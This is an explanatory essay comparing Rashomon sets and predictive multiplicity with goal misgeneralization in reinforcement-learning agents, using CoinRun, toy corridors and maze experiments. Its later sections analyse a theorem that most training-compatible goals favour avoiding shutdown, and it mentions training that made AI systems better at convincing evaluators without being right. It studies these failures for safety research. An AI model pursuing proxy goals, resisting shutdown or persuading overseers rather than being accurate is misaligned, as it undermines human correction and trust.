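# Goal Misgeneralization and Rashomon Sets: Multiplicity of Learned Goals

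## Rashomon sets, learned goals and the proposed comparison

For most data sets, a machine-learning program could return many different models that fit about equally well. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, and the near-best models together form a Rashomon set. Goal misgeneralization is a failure of artificial agents, which are programs that learn to act by trial and error. It occurs when an agent that did well in training still acts competently in a new situation but pursues something its designers did not intend.

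Goal misgeneralization resembles the multiplicity of models in a Rashomon set. A good training score does not determine which model training produced, and it also seems not to determine which goal an agent learned. One could therefore treat the goals that fit an agent's training as a Rashomon set and ask how many there are and where they disagree, although it is not obvious that the definitions allow this.

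### Many good models for one data set

The statistician Leo Breiman named the Rashomon effect after Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon* (1950), in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories about them. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Breiman (2001) first illustrated the effect with linear regression. Suppose an analyst has 30 variables and wants the best equation that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 possible sets of five. The analyst normally keeps the equation with the smallest squared error, but many others usually come within 1 per cent of it, and these equations lead to different conclusions about which variables matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data, with new random starting weights each time, and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

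Breiman was concerned with explanation. If many models predict equally well, good prediction is not enough to show that any one of them describes how the data came about. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, draws the same conclusion, that modellers could not determine which model generated the data. The effect is easy to reproduce. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, fitted seven types of model to loan data from FICO, an American credit-scoring company, and got test accuracies between 69.7 and 73.8 per cent. Scrambling one variable, an external estimate of the borrower's risk, raised the loss of the boosted decision trees by 18 per cent, but raised the loss of the most accurate model, a two-layer additive model, by only 1 per cent.

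Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, give the formal definition. Let F be a class of models, such as all decision trees up to some depth. Let L(f) be the average loss of a model f on the training data, and let f₀ be the model in F with the lowest loss. The Rashomon set is then

R(F, ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f₀) + ε }.

The tolerance ε (Semenova and colleagues write θ) is how much worse than the best model another model may score and still belong to the set. Membership depends on F and ε as well as on the data. If the analyst allows deeper trees, new members can appear, but the best loss may also fall, and then some old members drop out even though their own losses have not changed.

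### Counting the disagreements

Models in the same Rashomon set can disagree about individual people. A borrower whom one model accepts may be a borrower whom another, equally accurate model rejects. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, call this predictive multiplicity and measure it in two ways. Both start from a baseline classifier h₀, the one with the lowest training error. Write c(h, i) = 1 if a competing classifier h contradicts h₀ on training case i, and 0 if it does not. Over n cases,

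ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ maxₕ c(h, i)

discrepancy = maxₕ (1/n) Σᵢ c(h, i)

where h ranges over the Rashomon set. The formulas differ only in the place of the maximum. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one competitor contradicts the baseline, whichever competitor that is. Discrepancy is the largest share that any single competitor contradicts, so it bounds how many decisions could change if a lender swapped one model for another.

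A toy example shows the difference. A lender has records of ten borrowers and a class of three classifiers. A plus stands for repayment and a minus for default.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome | + | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − | − | |
| h₀ | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − | − | − | 1 |
| h₁ | + | + | + | − | + | + | − | − | − | − | 2 |
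| h₂ | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | 2 |

With a tolerance of 0.1, all three classifiers belong to the Rashomon set, since the lowest error rate is 0.1 and the other two are 0.2. Classifier h₁ differs from the baseline on borrowers 4, 5 and 6, and h₂ differs from it on 5, 6 and 7, so discrepancy is 30 per cent. Ambiguity is 40 per cent, because the predictions for four borrowers (4 to 7) depend on the choice of model. With any smaller tolerance, the set contains only h₀ and both measures are zero.

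Real data can show disagreement on a similar scale at a much smaller tolerance. On the COMPAS data set, which records whether people accused of crimes went on to reoffend, Marx and colleagues found a model only 1 per cent less accurate than the best that gave a different prediction for over 17 per cent of individuals. The choice of model affected the predictions for 44 per cent. Multiplicity can occur even at a tolerance of zero. Marx and colleagues construct a problem with 100 data points and four equally accurate linear classifiers, where ambiguity is 100 per cent.

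They also prove that discrepancy is at most twice the baseline's error rate plus ε. When there are only two possible answers, two classifiers can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so the number of conflicts cannot exceed their combined number of errors. In the toy case the bound is 2 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3, which h₁ and h₂ both reach.

This bound matters for the comparison with goals because it also covers perfect training performance. Two classifiers that make no training errors agree with the true label on every training case, and therefore with each other. Ambiguity and discrepancy, which Marx and colleagues define on the training data, are then zero. The classifiers may still give opposite answers on new kinds of input, so the standard measures can miss the kind of disagreement that goal misgeneralization would require.

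### Underspecification

Disagreement on new inputs falls under a different idea, underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that score equally well on held-out data from the training distribution (the mix of cases that training draws on). They compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which has many solutions. The differences between the predictors show up only when the mix of cases changes, and D'Amour and colleagues found such differences between models trained identically except for the random seed.

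D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, another reason models fail on new data. Their example of structural failure is a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks carried real information about the diagnosis, so the best predictor on those data had to use them, and any well-trained network would probably share the defect. Under underspecification, the set may contain a model that would behave well after deployment, but the training score does not distinguish it from the others. *Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021), a later comment on Breiman's paper, treats underspecification as the Rashomon effect under another name. That is fair, though the emphasis has moved from how the models describe the data to how they behave on other data.

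### Agents, rewards and goals

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by reward instead of by labelled answers. Its usual formal model is the Markov decision process, which Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, define compactly. At each step the environment is in some state. The agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. A reward function assigns each step a number. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing: for every state, it gives an action or a probability for each action. The return adds up the rewards over time and shrinks later ones by a discount factor γ, a number below 1:

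return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 10 that arrives after 50 steps adds about 6.1 to the return, and the same reward after 100 steps adds about 3.7. Training adjusts the policy to increase its expected return. Unlike a classifier, the agent is never told which action was right, and its own actions help determine which states it meets next.

The standard example of goal misgeneralization comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the game; everything else gives 0. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they tested it on levels with the coin in a random reachable place, the agent generally ignored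 the coin and ran to the end of the level.

In goal misgeneralization, as Langosco and colleagues define it, an agent trained on one reward function earns little of that reward in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward function. Here the intended goal is the coin, and the right-hand end is a proxy goal, meaning one that favours the same behaviour in all or most training situations. If the agent had fallen into pits or got stuck against obstacles, that would have been a capability failure, because it would no longer have acted competently towards any goal.

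Langosco and colleagues test whether an agent "appears" to pursue a goal by comparing two explanations of its paths through the test levels. The first is that the agent pursues some reward function. The second is that it is a "device", which follows a fixed rule with no goal behind it. Each explanation averages over many candidates, weighted by their prior plausibility. A policy counts as misgeneralizing its goal if test reward is low and the first explanation makes the observed paths more probable, on average, than the second. The calculation also gives a probability for each candidate reward function, so several goals can remain plausible given the evidence.

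They name two necessary conditions. The training levels must vary enough for the agent to learn robust skills, since an agent that has memorized a sequence of moves has no skills to carry over to new levels. Some proxy must also correlate with the intended goal in training and diverge from it in the test. Even together, these conditions don't guarantee that the agent learns the proxy. In their view, that depends mostly on the inductive bias of the network and the training algorithm, meaning their tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit equally well.

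Goal misgeneralization does not require a mistake in the reward. The essay *Outer vs inner misalignment* distinguishes cases by how a policy that scored well in training behaves in a new environment. The policy may act incompetently, or competently and as its designers wished. It may also act competently but undesirably and still earn a high reward, in which case the designers chose the wrong reward function. Goal misgeneralization is competent but undesirable behaviour that the original reward function scores low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same distinction and gives an example of a wrong reward, in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right without making them right more often.

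The term "learned goal" is only loosely defined so far. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) extends the definition beyond reinforcement learning and requires only that the model's behaviour be consistent with a goal, not that the model represent the goal internally or desire to pursue it. On that reading, the learned goal is the one that best describes the agent's behaviour, and a reward function is used to model it.

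### Setting the two side by side

CoinRun illustrates the proposed comparison. An agent that competently seeks the coin and one that competently runs to the right-hand end both reach the coin in every training level. They earn the same return, so both goals would belong to the Rashomon set at any tolerance, even zero. Langosco and colleagues mention another candidate, running towards a tall, left-facing wall. An agent that stayed near the start would earn nothing, so its goal would be excluded. If the coin were moved to a ledge halfway along the level, goals that earned the same return in training would lead to different behaviour, and an agent that ran to the end would miss the reward.

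One may call the ledge a distinguishing situation, because an agent that pursues the proxy goal there scores worse on the intended goal than one that pursues the intended goal. A difference in behaviour alone would not be enough. Unlike two classifiers that give opposite answers, which cannot both be right, two agents can take different routes to the same coin and both collect it.

| Rashomon sets | Candidate counterpart for goals | In doubt? |
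|---|---|---|
| Model f from a class F | Learned goal, modelled as a reward function from some class of candidates | Yes: a trained agent may not have a single goal |
| Loss on the training data | Shortfall from the best training return when an agent pursues the goal | Yes: a goal earns no return until some process, perfect or flawed, turns it into actions |
| Tolerance ε | Largest shortfall that still counts as good training performance | Only as far as the loss is |
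| Prediction for a case | Action in a state, or a whole course of behaviour | Yes: actions build on one another, and many goals can lie behind the same behaviour |
| Conflicting prediction | Distinguishing situation | Partly: it may lie outside anything training covered |

Competence, which belongs to the goal side, has no counterpart in the table. Langosco and colleagues point out that capability failures and goal failures are hard to disentangle in supervised learning, whereas reinforcement learning allows a formal distinction. They still liken goal misgeneralization to supervised models that rely on unreliable features, and to the known problem that inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out a reward function from behaviour, may be unable to identify the true one.

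A more modest comparison would cover only policies, and two existing definitions of a Rashomon set do this without mentioning goals. Policies can be scored by expected return, so the usual definition carries over with little change to the set of all policies whose expected return is within ε of the best. Shihab and colleagues define this set but warn that the step from supervised learning to reinforcement learning "is not immediate", because what an auditor can learn depends on which states the auditor queries and how easily the policy reaches them. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) sets a stricter condition, under which the policies must behave identically throughout an environment and differ only internally, for instance in which inputs they rely on.

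No publication seems to state the full comparison between Rashomon sets and learned goals, so anyone who wants to test it has to assemble it from partial work. Several pieces come from research on goals that doesn't use the Rashomon terminology. Krakovna and Kramar, in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), define a "training-compatible goal set" as the reward functions under which everything the agent does in training is optimal. Armstrong and colleagues, in *CoinRun* (2023), propose learning several reward hypotheses from the same training data. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), which is mainly about how to get a model to report what it knows, includes a lemma close to the core of the comparison. It states that if a training environment is ambiguous between goals, training an agent in it may result in goal misgeneralization. *Reinforcement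 Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, an online write-up of a summer-school discussion, raises the question of which compatible goal training selects, and whether an implicit preference for simplicity determines the selection.

*Colour versus shape goal misgeneralization* reports on more than 1,000 maze agents and attributes to underspecification the changes in preferences that can occur when agents are retrained with the same procedure. *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment*, by Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues, applies the concept to reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. Reward models that perform alike on familiar data can assign very different rewards to what the trained language model later writes. Researchers can compare these explicit objectives by their scores, but they cannot read a trained agent's goal in the same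 way.

The statistical literature has hardly addressed the multiplicity of learned goals. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, reviewed 80 papers and listed many forms of multiplicity besides predictions, including fairness, model complexity and robustness to unfamiliar data, but not learned goals. Under their general definition, two models exhibit multiplicity if they perform similarly on every chosen measure of performance but differ by more than a threshold on some other measure. This definition could cover goals, but applying it would first require a rule for deciding when a goal fits the training data, and then a way to measure how far apart two goals are.

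## What it takes for a goal to fit the training data

A goal such as "reach the coin" has no training performance until an agent acts on it, so the membership condition for a Rashomon set does not apply directly to goals. Applying it requires a rule that assigns each goal a loss, and there is more than one possible rule.

### Parameters, policies and reward functions

When people say that many "solutions" fit an agent's training, they may mean network parameters, policies or reward functions. The parameters are the numerical weights that training adjusts, and the policy is how the network behaves with those weights. Many weight settings give the same policy. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer along with their connections changes the list of weights but none of the agent's actions. A reward function is a hypothesis about what the agent pursues, distinct from both its weights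 and its policy.

*Goal Misgeneralization* models training as using a score to choose from a family of functions, one for each setting of the parameters. The score depends on the function and the training data. For an agent, the function is a policy, which maps states or past observations to actions. Two settings with the same policy get the same score, unless the loss also penalizes the weights themselves, so ranking parameters amounts to ranking policies. Training uses the designers' reward function to measure a policy's success, but doesn't score that reward function or any other.

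Even for policies, the link is a little indirect. Shihab and colleagues define the set of near-best policies using the expected return, but many algorithms minimize a stand-in for it computed from recorded steps.

Researchers can't tell which goal an agent has learned from the training loss alone. One method, described in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is to place trained agents in evaluation environments and derive a preference function from their behavior.

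A goal can, however, borrow a loss from the policies that pursue it. Let J(π) be the return that policy π earns in training under the designers' reward, and let J_max be the highest possible value. For a candidate reward function R, take a policy π that is optimal for R in the training environment. The goal's shortfall is then

shortfall = J_max − J(π).

R may have several optimal policies, and these may earn different amounts of the designers' reward, so there is more than one way to measure how well R fits the training data. Under the smallest shortfall among these policies, R fits if an agent with this goal could have done well in training, while under the largest, R fits only if the agent was bound to do well. Classifiers don't require this choice, because each makes one set of predictions and has one loss.

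### A corridor with one coin

For example, suppose a corridor has five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The agent starts in cell 3 and moves one cell left or right at each step; a move into an end wall leaves it where it is. Throughout training, a coin lies in cell 5, and each step that ends in the coin's cell earns a reward of 1. The run never ends, and the discount factor is 0.9. An agent that always goes right reaches cell 5 on its second step and stays there, so its return is 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, the highest any policy can achieve.

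The state consists of the agent's cell and the coin's cell. The coin is in cell 5 during training and in cell 1 in a later test, so there are ten states, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies that pick one move in each. To earn 9 in training, a policy must go right in cells 3, 4 and 5 when the coin is in cell 5. The other seven choices don't affect the training return, so 128 policies tie for the best. These 128 policies form a Rashomon set with zero tolerance, and the definition of that set does not involve a goal. When the coin is in cell 1, only 16 of them go straight to it and stay there.

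"Always go right" is optimal in training for each of these three reward functions. The coin reward gives 1 for each step that ends in the coin's cell, the right-end reward gives 1 for each step that ends in cell 5, and the constant reward gives 1 for every step. The coin and right-end rewards are equal in every training state, so no amount of further training in this corridor could distinguish them. The constant reward gives every policy a return of 10, so every policy is optimal for it.

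| Goal | Shortfall in training, smallest to largest | Best first move with the coin in cell 1 | Coin reward earned there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | 0 | Left | 9 |
| Reach the right end | 0 | Right | 0 |
| Constant reward | 0 to 9 | Either | 0 to 9 |

When the coin is in cell 1, an agent that pursues the right end earns none of the available 9, so this is a distinguishing situation. Under the constant reward, no move is better than any other, either here or in training. Whether the constant reward fits the training data therefore depends on the rule. It gets a perfect score if the rule counts the smallest shortfall and the worst possible score if the rule counts the largest. A goal of reaching the left end has a shortfall of 9 under both rules.

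Whether a reward function fits the training data can also depend on seemingly unimportant details of the environment. If the run ended at the coin, as it does in CoinRun, an agent with a constant reward of 1 per step would do best never to touch the coin, so "always go right" would no longer be optimal for that reward.

### The training-compatible goal set

Krakovna and Kramar, in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, avoid the choice between smallest and largest shortfall by starting from the behaviour of one trained agent. They divide the states into S_train, which the agent visited during training, and the rest. For each state s in S_train, let a(s) be the action that the trained agent would take. The training-compatible goal set is then

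G_T = { R : for every s in S_train, a(s) has the highest expected return in s under R }.

The training-compatible goal set G_T resembles a Rashomon set, except that it uses many reward functions to score one agent's actions, whereas a Rashomon set uses one loss to score many models. The designers' reward affects G_T only by having helped to produce that agent. Two agents that reach the same coin by different, equally short routes can therefore have different training-compatible goal sets, even though both earned the full return.

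Krakovna and Kramar describe a version of CoinRun in which S_train contains only states with the coin at the end of the level. G_T then includes reward functions for reaching the coin and reward functions for reaching the end. In the corridor, G_T includes both of these and the constant reward, which is one of many reward functions that fit because they rule out no behavior.

The definition is very strict. It has no ε, so each of the agent's actions must be the best one in every state that training visited. Suppose exploration sometimes took the agent into cell 2 during training, and it learned to go left there. It would still earn the full 9 from its usual start in cell 3. But left is not the best move in cell 2 under the coin reward, so that reward would drop out of the set even though the agent was trained on it, while the constant reward would stay. Krakovna and Kramar avoid such cases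 by assuming that the training algorithm produces a policy that is optimal on the training data.

Other definitions compare pairs of goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if they have exactly the same optimal policies under every training distribution. The coin and the right end meet this condition, but the coin and the constant reward do not, because "always go left" is optimal only for the constant reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a looser condition, under which a proxy goal need only lead to similar optimal behaviour to the true goal in most training situations. This is closer to a Rashomon set, though "similar" and "most" would need numbers to serve as a tolerance.

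### A theorem about shutdown

Krakovna and Kramar use G_T to predict whether an agent will avoid shutdown in a state it has not seen before, where one action shuts it down and the others let it carry on. They conclude that, under certain assumptions, at least n/(n+1) of the training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, where n is the number of certain states the agent could reach and revisit if it isn't shut down.

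An example shows where the fraction comes from. Suppose the agent can either shut down or enter one of three rooms and stay there. A reward function assigns the numbers 40, 3, 2 and 1 to these four outcomes, and the discount factor is again 0.9. The agent receives the shutdown reward once but a room's reward at every step, so a room's return is ten times its number. If shutdown has the 40, it is worth 40 and the best room is worth 30, so the agent shuts down. If the 40 is swapped with any room's number, that room is worth 400 and the agent goes there. Each reward function that favours shutdown therefore yields three others that favour avoiding it, so at most a quarter of reward functions favour shutdown. The share can be lower. If the largest number were 8 instead of 40, no arrangement would favour shutdown, because some room would always be worth more.

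The general proof has the same form. A recurrent state is one the agent can be sure of returning to under some policy. Its discounted visit count is the sum of the agent's visits, with later ones weighted less. If this count is above 1 and shutdown is optimal, the shutdown state must have a higher reward than the recurrent state. Swapping the two rewards then makes shutdown worse than the recurrent state. With n such states there are n swaps, and each gives a different reward function because each assigns the highest reward among these states to a different state. The counting step relies on a broader result about decision procedures that can be redirected by swapping rewards. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies this result to a range of agents, from optimal to random ones.

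The number n depends on how much the agent discounts the future. If the agent goes to a room 30 steps away and stays there, the discounted visit count is about 0.47 at a discount factor of 0.9, which is too low for the room to add to n. At a discount factor of 0.99, the count is about 75, so the room adds to n. An agent that discounts the future less therefore has more alternatives to shutdown that count toward n, which raises the guaranteed fraction.

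One step of the proof needs more care. Each exchange must produce a reward function that is still in G_T, and Krakovna and Kramar argue that it does because it changes only the rewards of unvisited states. But training can constrain those rewards too. Even if no training run ever entered cell 1 of the corridor, a reward of 100 there would make left the best move from cell 3, so that reward function would not be compatible with an agent that goes right. The step is sound if the agent cannot reach the new states from the training states, as in the corridor, where the coin never moves during a run. The published assumption is only the reverse, that the agent cannot reach any training state from the new state.

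The theorem is also about avoiding shutdown, while the paper's title refers to seeking power. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects to this substitution in several similar results, because an agent that keeps its options open or stays switched on need not be trying to gain power over anyone.

### What the theorem assumes

Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions and ask for work that relaxes them:

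- The agent learns a goal during training.
- Training selects this goal at random, with equal probability, from the training-compatible set.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- Rewards are never negative.
- The discount factor is high.
- The agent cannot reach any training state from the new state.

A Rashomon set requires only a class of models, a loss and a tolerance, so it needs none of these assumptions. The last four on the list are there to make the proof work, and later work might well weaken them, but the two about goals affect the comparison with Rashomon sets.

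Krakovna and Kramar use "goal" to mean internal representations of favoured and disfavoured outcomes, which they simplify to a reward function. A set of near-best classifiers contains the classifiers themselves, so it involves no such internal representations. If an agent turned out to have no goal in this sense, its policy would still belong to the set of near-best policies. G_T, the set of reward functions under which the agent's training actions are optimal, would also still exist, but there would be no reason to expect any of them to govern what the agent does next.

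Theorems of this type also restrict the form of the goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that they assume an agent that maximizes a discounted sum of separate rewards. "Visit every cell exactly once" is a clear goal for the corridor, but no reward that depends only on the current cell can express it. A Rashomon set is restricted in a similar way, because its members depend on the class F that the analyst chose.

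The theorem implies that most compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, but it doesn't establish which of them training tends to produce. Predicting an agent's behaviour from this count relies on the assumption that training draws the agent's goal at random from the compatible ones. Ambiguity and discrepancy don't need this assumption, because both use the largest disagreement in the set rather than probabilities.

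Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates the theorem but rejects the assumption that all compatible reward functions are equally likely. Under that assumption, he argues, training would have no influence on behaviour in situations that it did not include. In his example, someone who has learned not to steal will leave an unattended albino snake alone, although the situation is new and offers many other options. Trained systems also learn general features, such as what theft is, so one that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. By the same reasoning, an agent might have learned from similar situations that it should comply with a request to shut down.

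This is a strong objection to the random draw, and CoinRun supports it. In the corridor, a uniform draw would make the rewards with the coin in cell 1 independent of everything that happened in training, so by symmetry as many reward functions would favour going left from cell 3 as going right. When the coin was moved in CoinRun, however, the agents generally ran to the end of the level instead of scattering in this way. A uniform draw therefore fails to predict even the standard case of goal misgeneralization. But CoinRun also limits what one can infer from the snake, because its agents carried the wrong regularity over from the training levels to new ones.

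The theorem would also hold under a weaker assumption than a uniform draw, namely that swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and a recurrent state never changes a reward function's probability. Tarsney uses a condition of this kind, which he calls symmetry, to represent complete ignorance about an agent's final goals. Symmetry also makes sense when there are infinitely many reward functions, where, as Thorstad notes, "equally likely" needs a more exact definition. But it is a doubtful assumption about a trained agent, because training may well have included situations that resemble shutdown.

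The weaker claim that training can produce the wrong goal doesn't require probabilities. The lemma on ambiguous environments in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* covers any training method that might return any of the agents that perform optimally throughout training. It also requires that the policies that are best for the wrong goal do very badly on the training goal in some new situation. The goals of reaching the coin and reaching the right end meet this condition. However, the lemma can't be used to estimate how often such a failure would happen.

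### How much of near-equal loss survives

Near-equal loss applies directly to policies but only indirectly to goals. To apply it to goals, we must first fix a planner, the process that turns a goal into actions (the corridor example assumed a perfect one), and then choose a rule for ties, where a goal has several optimal policies. Every reward function then has a shortfall, and those with a shortfall within ε form a set much like a Rashomon set. The coin and right-end goals both belong to this set for any ε, under either rule for ties.

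G_T is a narrower set. If the trained agent earned the full return, every reward function in G_T has a smallest shortfall of zero, because the agent's own policy is optimal for it. The converse fails for the agent with the odd habit in cell 2, because the coin reward has a smallest shortfall of zero but is not in G_T.

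## How the tolerance decides which goals stay in the set

In the corridor, the coin goal and the right-end goal earned the same return in training, so no tolerance could separate them. Training levels often vary more. Among thousands of generated levels, a few may have the coin somewhere else, and an agent that runs to the right end loses reward in those levels. Its goal stays in the set only if that loss, averaged over all the training levels, is within ε.

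### Rare mistakes cost little on average

Suppose distinguishing situations make up a share α of training, and an agent that pursues the proxy goal loses ℓ in them on average, compared with the best policy. In all other situations it loses nothing. Its shortfall is then

J_max − J(π) = αℓ.

If returns run from 0 to 1, then α = 0.02 and ℓ = 0.8 give a shortfall of 0.016. The policy is in the set at a tolerance of 0.05 but not at 0.01. In the next table, ℓ stays at 0.8 and α varies.

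| Share of distinguishing situations (α) | Shortfall | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | out | out | out |
| 0.02 | 0.016 | in | out | out |
| 0.001 | 0.0008 | in | in | out |
| 0 | 0 | in | in | in |

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general result of this kind in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. A level is one complete environment, such as a maze with fixed walls and a fixed starting point. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal there is also optimal for the intended goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best return on the intended goal. C-distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment, and all other levels are non-distinguishing.

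By Theorem 1, if α ≤ ε, there is a policy that comes within ε of the best training return and is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment, but falls more than βC short of the best deployment return on the intended goal.

The proof constructs a policy that follows a proxy-optimal policy losing more than C in each C-distinguishing level, and any proxy-optimal policy in every other level. The agent can observe which level it is in, so these choices combine into a single policy. In training, this policy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the others, so its shortfall is at most α, which is at most ε. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of levels. With β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, its average loss is more than 0.45, however small the shortfall was in training.

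The condition α ≤ ε is sufficient but not necessary for the policy to be in the set. In the example with a shortfall of 0.016, α is 0.02, but the policy would still be in the set at a tolerance of 0.018. The policy in the proof loses more than C in every distinguishing level, so if α is above zero, its training shortfall is more than αC, and it is outside the set when ε is αC or less. With α = 0.02 and C = 0.5, the policy is certainly in the set when ε is 0.02 or more and certainly outside it when ε is 0.01 or less.

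The theorem shows only that such a policy is possible. The same set also contains policies that pursue the intended goal in every level, and the theorem gives no probability that training will return either kind. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave inductive bias out of the model. Their definition of a distinguishing level is also broad, because a level qualifies if just one of the policies that tie for best on the proxy goal does badly on the intended goal. If walls block the mouse from the corner, every policy is optimal for the corner goal, including one that avoids the cheese. The level therefore counts as distinguishing, although a real agent might well eat the cheese.

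An analyst who studies a Rashomon set chooses the tolerance ε. In the theorem, by contrast, ε describes how far from the optimum training may stop. Nobody chooses that distance directly, although longer training should reduce it.

### Replacing the average with the worst case

A smaller ε can exclude proxy goals, but it would have to be tiny if the situations that distinguish a proxy from the intended goal are rare. If one level in 100,000 distinguishes them and an agent pursuing the proxy loses 0.8 there, its average shortfall is 0.000008, so ε would have to be smaller than that. The alternative is to keep the tolerance and change the loss.

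Abdel Sadek and colleagues do this with regret. A policy's regret in a level is the best possible return in that level minus the policy's own return. Ordinary training tries to make average regret small over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax regret training tries to make regret small on the worst mix that an adversary, an algorithm that looks for high-regret levels, could choose. The two conditions for near-optimality are

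ordinary training: average regret over the training levels ≤ ε

minimax regret: largest regret in any level ≤ ε.

The policy with a shortfall of 0.016 has an average regret of 0.016. But its average regret in the distinguishing levels is 0.8, so its largest regret is at least 0.8. The minimax condition would therefore exclude it from the set at any tolerance below 0.8, however rare those levels were.

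By Theorem 2, a policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best return on the intended goal in deployment, for any mix of the available levels. An agent that can observe its level could act optimally in all of them, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of this optimum therefore has regret of at most ε in each level, and so also on average over any mix. Conversely, a policy within ε of the best return on every mix is within ε of the minimax optimum.

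The policy from Theorem 1 therefore cannot be in the minimax set if ε ≤ βC, but it might be at a larger tolerance. Theorem 2 limits how much return an agent can lose but does not identify the agent's goal, so an agent could still pursue the proxy goal wherever this reduces return by at most ε.

The guarantee holds only if training can include the distinguishing levels once the adversary finds them, the reward in those levels is correct, and the agent can observe which level it is in. If two levels look the same but require different actions, no policy has zero regret in both, and the bound may have to be looser. If the adversary keeps choosing such a pair because its regret stays high, the agent is not trained to reduce smaller regrets in other levels.

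It also matters that the adversary maximizes regret instead of minimizing return. In a maze where walls surround the cheese, every policy earns nothing, so an adversary that looks for low returns can choose such mazes, from which the agent learns nothing. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues used an adversary that minimized return, about 80 per cent of the levels it kept were unsolvable under most training mixes, compared with about 18 per cent from the ordinary generator. The agents did not learn to perform well in any levels. An unsolvable maze has zero regret, so an adversary that measured regret accurately would give it no priority.

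### Mazes with rare counterexamples

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary and regret-based training in three kinds of maze. Each has a 13-by-13 grid with random walls and a mouse that the agent controls:

- In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese usually lies in the top-left corner. The intended goal is the cheese and the proxy goal is the corner.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese and a dish usually share a cell. The proxy goal is the dish, and reaching either object ends the run.
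- In Keys and Chests, the mouse needs a key to open each chest, and only chests give reward. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests. The distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that values keys for their own sake wastes time collecting more than it can use.

The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with baselines in which none or all of the levels were distinguishing. Each agent trained for 200 million steps (400 million in Keys and Chests) and was then tested on 256 distinguishing levels.

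Ordinary training used domain randomization, which keeps drawing new levels from a fixed mix. The two regret-based methods kept a buffer of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and trained the agent on those. Robust prioritized level replay can only reuse levels it has drawn from the original mix, while ACCEL also edits levels, such as by moving a wall or the mouse's starting cell. In the main experiments, no edit could turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

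Calculating regret requires the best possible return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried two ways of getting it. One computed it exactly with an algorithm written for these mazes. The other estimated it as the highest return the agent had ever achieved in the level, the kind of estimate available in practice.

With domain randomization, agents misgeneralized in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests until about 10 per cent of the training levels were distinguishing, but in Cheese on a Dish 1 per cent was enough to prevent this. All the regret-based methods succeeded in Cheese in the Corner at 1 per cent. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three mazes at every share above zero, down to 1 in 100,000. The adversaries generally worked as the theory predicts, by choosing distinguishing levels more often than they appeared in the original mix.

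The agents remained capable despite these failures. They still did well in non-distinguishing levels, and in distinguishing levels they earned high returns on the proxy goal, which no one had used as a training reward. The failures in Cheese in the Corner also reduced average return in training very little. When 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, an agent that ignored the cheese in all of them could lose at most 0.01 from its average return.

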